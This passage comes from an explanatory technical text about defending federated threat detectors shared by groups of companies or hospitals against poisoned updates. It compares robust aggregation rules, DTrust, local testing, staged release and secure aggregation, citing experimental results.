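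That test would catch a clumsy attacker, but trees that worked normally on everything except one chosen attack would show no such drop. The result also comes from a single run, and the vote would fail if two of the three members were bad.

### How many bad members to expect

Many published attacks and defences assume that a large share of members are malicious, up to 25% in the attacks and 50% in the defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues found. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for those who manipulate updates directly, because manipulating updates requires breaking into each phone and keeping access to it.

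At those levels, simple defences worked well. With plain averaging, manipulated updates from 0.01% of the phones reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 10 points on three tasks, although the paper elsewhere gives a loss of about 2 points for the task with the highest figure. With any of three robust rules, including a simple limit on the size of updates, the loss was at most about 1 point. Chance accounted for part of this result, because the server samples the phones and many rounds include none that send manipulated updates.

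A group of ten companies has no such protection. One bad member makes up 10% of every round, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for manipulated phones.

They nevertheless think that manipulated updates are an impractical threat in company groups. They argue that companies sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and that an attacker would need lasting control of the training system, whereas most data breaches are brief and the intruders only steal information. Bi and colleagues make the same assumption. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoned data in a group of 50 companies and found no effect, but the poison came from a small share of the companies' customers. The test does not show what would happen if an intruder controlled everything one company sent.

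This argument is weaker for groups that share threat detectors. As with false indicators, a contract does not stop an intruder, and these groups exist because intruders get into their members' networks, sometimes for weeks. An intruder in one hospital who wants to attack nine others has a strong reason to tamper with the detector that all ten use. But the intruder would first have to find and understand the training system, and may prefer to steal data or demand a ransom straight away.

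It seems reasonable for a group of ten to prepare for one bad member, perhaps two. Experiments with 1% bad members are too mild a test for such a group, and those with 40% are probably too harsh.

### Rules that limit one member's influence

Suppose five members send updates of 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 2.0 for one weight. The mean is 0.44, and nearly all of it comes from the last member. Several rules reduce that member's influence. In the formulas, uᵢ is the update from member i, n is the number of members and m is the number of bad members the server prepares for.

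- **Clipping.** The server shrinks long updates, as in differential privacy. With the limit C at 0.5, the last update becomes 0.5 and the mean 0.14.
- **Coordinate median.** For each weight separately, the server takes the middle value, which is 0.1 here.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each weight, the server drops the m highest and m lowest values and averages the other n − 2m. With m at 1, the result is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.07.
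- **Krum.** The server compares whole updates instead of single weights. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, Σ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. Here the last update scores 7.22 and the others 0.01 each, so the result is either 0 or 0.1. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.
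- **Clustering.** The server groups similar updates and averages only the largest group. Without the last update, the mean is 0.05.

A rule called FLTrust relies on data instead of a majority. The server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own to get a reference update u₀, and gives each member a trust score:

trust score = max(0, cosine similarity of uᵢ and u₀)

It then rescales every update to the length of u₀ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. An update that points away from the reference gets no weight.

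Reputation systems carry scores over from one round to the next. A simple version is:

new reputation = β × old reputation + (1 − β) × this round's score

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines several signals, including how consistently a member performs and how unusual its updates look, into a graded score instead of a verdict of good or bad.

The table shows how many bad members each rule can tolerate in a group of ten.

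| Rule | Bad members tolerated, out of 10 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | Everyone is honest |
| Clipping | No fixed number | Small pushes do little harm, even when repeated |
| Median | 4 | Honest updates are similar |
| Trimmed mean | Up to 4 | Honest updates are similar, and the server drops enough values |
| Krum | 3 | Honest updates are similar, and the server knows the maximum number of bad members |
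| Clustering | Usually 4 | Honest members form the largest group |
| FLTrust | No fixed number, possibly a majority | The trusted data cover what the detector has to learn |
| Reputation | Depends on how the server scores each round | Bad members behave badly most of the time |

Krum needs more than 2m + 2 members to tolerate m bad ones, so a group of five can tolerate one bad member and a group of three or four cannot tolerate any. For all these rules, "tolerate" means that bad members cannot move the result arbitrarily far, though they can still move it a little in every round.

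### How the rules perform

Bi and colleagues tested two of the rules in a larger group of simulated phones, again with fully reversed labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the spam detector lost.

| Bad members | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 98.6 | 44.6 | 22.3 |

Both rules helped a great deal at 20% and 30% but left heavy losses at 40%. The figure of 98.6 is odd because it amounts to the detector's entire accuracy. It would mean the detector got every message wrong, which is far worse than guessing, even though 60% of the members were honest.

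The rules also reduce performance when nobody attacks. The malware detector scored 98.5% with plain averaging, 97.7% with Multi-Krum and 97.3% with the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean also needed more than twice as many rounds to train the spam detector. Accuracy can fall much further when members' data differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging on uneven image data, but only 46.9% for Krum, which keeps a single member's update and discards the rest.

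Attackers who know the rule can also design updates to get past it. Muallem and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which such attacks defeated both Krum and the median under certain conditions. Bi and colleagues found that with many bad members, robust rules sometimes had no effect or made the damage worse. Bi and colleagues advise testing a rule on the intended task before relying on it.

Clipping slowed the fall in *CELEST*'s score but did not stop it from reaching 0.11, because five bad members pushed the model in the same direction every round. A tighter limit would have slowed them further, but it noticeably harmed the detector's normal performance.

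Grouping members has given more encouraging results. *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) describes a method that scores members, compares their scores and uses clustering to find outliers. The method raised the accuracy of a poisoned intrusion detector from 84.3% to 97.1%. Muallem and colleagues note that the test assumed that members had similar data, which makes a bad member much easier to spot.

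Backdoors are harder to contain than general damage. In 2019, Ziteng Sun and colleagues found that clipping updates and adding a little noise stopped the backdoors they tried. A year later, Hongyi Wang and colleagues got past such defences with backdoors triggered by rare inputs. Honest members have few such inputs in their data, so their updates do little to undo these backdoors. Both groups worked mainly with images and text, but the second result is worrying for intrusion detection, where the inputs that matter most are rare.

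### A liar or a first victim

The update of 2.0 in the example may come from a member that wants to corrupt the detector, or equally from an honest hospital that is the first to meet a new attack and has learned to recognise it. A rule based only on the five numbers will handle both cases identically, so any limit it places on a malicious update also applies to the honest hospital's.

The next table shows what happens as the new attack spreads. It hits the members that had sent 0 next, and each new victim also sends 2.0.

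| Members hit | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.24 | 2.0 | 1.37 |

With the median, the shared detector learns almost nothing about an attack until the attack has hit most of the members, and by then few are left to warn. The trimmed mean drops only one value from each end, so it starts to respond at the second victim, but two members sending false updates can also skew it. In a group of ten that guards against three malicious members, the updates from the first three victims may all be ignored.

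This is the same conflict that arose with differential privacy, where noise strong enough to hide one member's participation also hid what only that member had learned. (A real update covers thousands of weights, and a victim's update may look unusual in only some of them, so part of the lesson can still get through.)

Busnel and Lavaur (2025), in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, list uneven data and the identification of malicious contributions as separate challenges, but the example shows that they are closely connected. Lechevalier, Pahl and Autrel (2023) note that defences often assume all members have similar data. If that were true, members would have much less to learn from each other.

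More elaborate rules have the same problem. Clustering may exclude the victims of a campaign as a group, because attacks by the same botnet push their updates in similar directions, as the experiment by Röder and colleagues showed. FLTrust gives little weight to an update about an attack that is missing from the server's own data. Suppose the reference update is (1, 0), an ordinary member sends (0.9, 0.1), and the first victim sends (0.2, 2.0), where the second weight concerns the new attack. FLTrust gives the ordinary member a trust score of 0.99 and the victim a score of 0.10.

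Jamshidi and colleagues weight each member by the inverse of its error, so that members whose models fit badly have less influence. They argue that this contains poisoning unless a majority of members are compromised. If four members have an error of 0.1 and a fifth has an error of 0.5, the fifth gets about 5% of the total weight, whether it is a poisoner or a victim whose new traffic the model does not yet fit. The data stay with the members, so the server apparently has to trust the errors they report. If the fifth member falsely reported an error of 0.01, it would get about 71% of the total weight.

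Reputation can help a victim, because a hospital with a long record of useful updates may deserve the benefit of the doubt. But an intruder who breaks into that hospital inherits its reputation. If β is 0.9 and the hospital starts with a perfect record, its reputation would still be 0.9 after one thoroughly bad update and 0.48 after seven. Rahmati and Rahmati point out that an attacker can also keep a good reputation by alternating between honest and malicious behaviour.

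### Testing the effect of an update

A group can tell some liars from victims if it checks what an update does to the detector instead of how unusual it looks. Ongun and colleagues built a defence for *CELEST* on this principle and called it DTrust:

1. Each member keeps a small set of verified examples, its trust dataset. When a new common detector arrives, the member measures its error L on this set and compares it with the lowest error so far: (L − L_min) ÷ L_min.
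2. If the rise exceeds a threshold, the member sends the server its trust dataset and the number of the version that worked best.
3. The server checks the malicious examples with outside services such as VirusTotal, and confirms that the earlier version did better.
4. The server rebuilds the latest detector several times, leaving out a different member each time, and compares the errors: (L with the member − L without it) ÷ L without it.
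5. If leaving a member out makes a large enough difference, the server removes that member, undoes its updates and contacts it so that it can look for a breach.

Suppose a member's lowest error was 0.20 and the new detector's error is 0.60. If the server rebuilds the detector without member 7 and the error drops to 0.21, member 7 probably caused the increase.

The researchers tested DTrust with five bad members out of 30 and five helpers. The table gives the detector's score after one day.

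| Traffic the attacker wanted to hide | No defence | DTrust | No poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Attack on a web framework | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DTrust found the poisoning within four rounds, or two hours, in all three cases. This is the strongest result here for a threat detector, and the share of bad members, 17%, was realistic for a small group. But the attack was conspicuous because its updates were greatly exaggerated. A slower attack might stay below the threshold, so Ongun and colleagues suggest examining several past rounds together.

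DTrust is fairer than the median to the first victim of a new attack, because even a large update from that victim should leave the results on other members' examples about the same. The exception is when members disagree about what counts as an attack, as the IT support firm and the hospital did over remote-control software. An honest update from the hospital would make the detector worse for the firm, and the server might remove the hospital as a poisoner.

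The method also needs examples of the attack that the poisoner wants to hide. It may miss bad members who work together, because leaving out one at a time leaves the others' updates in. It also requires members to show the server some of their data.

Members can make a simpler check without sending data to anyone by running each new detector on their own recent traffic before adopting it. Every member has plenty of harmless traffic, so this easily catches a detector that raises far too many false alarms. If the old detector raised 1,000 alarms on yesterday's traffic and the new one raises 10,000, the member can keep the old one. The table shows what such tests can find.

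| What the poisoner wants | Test on recent harmless traffic | Test on known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Finds it | Does not find it |
| To hide an attack that a member has recorded | Does not find it | Finds it |
| To hide an attack that no member has recorded | Does not find it | Does not find it |
| A backdoor that needs a secret mark | Does not find it | Does not find it, unless the examples carry the mark |

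General damage should show up in one test or the other if it is large enough to matter.

Members can also test each other's models. Lechevalier and colleagues propose this approach, called cross-evaluation, for groups with uneven data. A group of ten would need 90 tests a round, and each member would see the others' models, which carries the privacy risks described earlier. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), members test models and send the server only a short report. On image data with 30% bad members, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 61.0% for plain averaging. It found all the bad members, but in some runs it also excluded one or two honest ones.

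### Asking for evidence, releasing slowly and going back

The group can ask the sender of an unusual update to support it with evidence, such as a malicious file or the address of a control server. A real victim can often provide this, and others can check it as they would any threat indicator. But the evidence only proves that the attack exists, so an intruder could attach genuine malware to an update that also contains a backdoor.

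It is safer for other members to train on the victim's samples themselves. If two more members in the example do this and also get about 2.0, three of the five updates agree and the median rises to about 2.0. The group then learns about the attack without trusting the victim's update. But the victim has to share examples of malicious traffic, which federated learning was meant to avoid, and the process takes time. It also works less well if the attack is polymorphic and the samples show only a few variants.

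In a staged release, one or two members run the new detector alongside the old one without letting it block anything. They compare the alarms and investigate any differences before the other members adopt it. Staging is good at finding false alarms and general damage, but it will miss a backdoor that activates only on a secret mark. During testing, the other members also lack protection against a new attack unless they have a shared indicator for it.

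If members discover poisoning after the release, they can go back to an earlier version, as long as someone has kept it. Going back discards what honest members have taught the detector since then. DTrust's server keeps all the earlier detectors and each member's most recent updates, so it can remove one member's latest contribution and keep the rest. Removing poisoning that began weeks earlier would require a much longer record, and each stored update gives an attacker more to steal and try to reconstruct data from.

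These checks are also the main protection against a dishonest server. The server applies the median and similar rules, so they don't help if the server itself sends out a poisoned detector. Members who test what they receive can still catch some of the damage.

### What remains possible under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot find their median, measure the distances that Krum needs, or compare each update with a reference. Clipping remains reliable only if every member proves cryptographically that it clipped its own update. Such proofs take extra computing and show only that an update is small, so a small poisoned update can still pass.

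One compromise is to add up updates in subgroups. Nine members could form three groups of three, and the server could take the median of the three sums. One bad member can then corrupt only its own group's sum, and the median limits the effect of that sum. Two bad members in different groups can defeat the rule. Each member is also less well hidden in a sum of three updates than in a sum of nine. When one hospital encounters a new attack, its group's sum becomes the outlier, and the server may lose what all three members had learned.

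A group can also apply a robust rule to encrypted updates, but this usually takes a lot of computation. Rahmati and Rahmati combine encrypted aggregation with a reputation system and report 96.8% accuracy on intrusion detection data with up to 40% bad members. A reputation system needs some information about each member separately, so a group considering this design should ask who can see that information and what it reveals.

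Members can still use local tests, staged release and rollback, because they receive the finished detector, but they can no longer tell who sent the poisoned update. DTrust's members would notice that their results had become worse, but the server could not rebuild the detector leaving out one member's update. The group could reject the round and go back to the previous version, but the bad member could then spoil the next round too.

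To get out of that cycle, members could agree in advance to reveal their updates for any round that one of them disputes with evidence. They would give up privacy for that round only. But a dishonest member could raise false disputes to see the others' updates, so the group would need to decide who sees them and limit how often each member can raise a dispute. For a group of ten hospitals, an auditor they all trust may be easier to arrange than a cryptographic solution.
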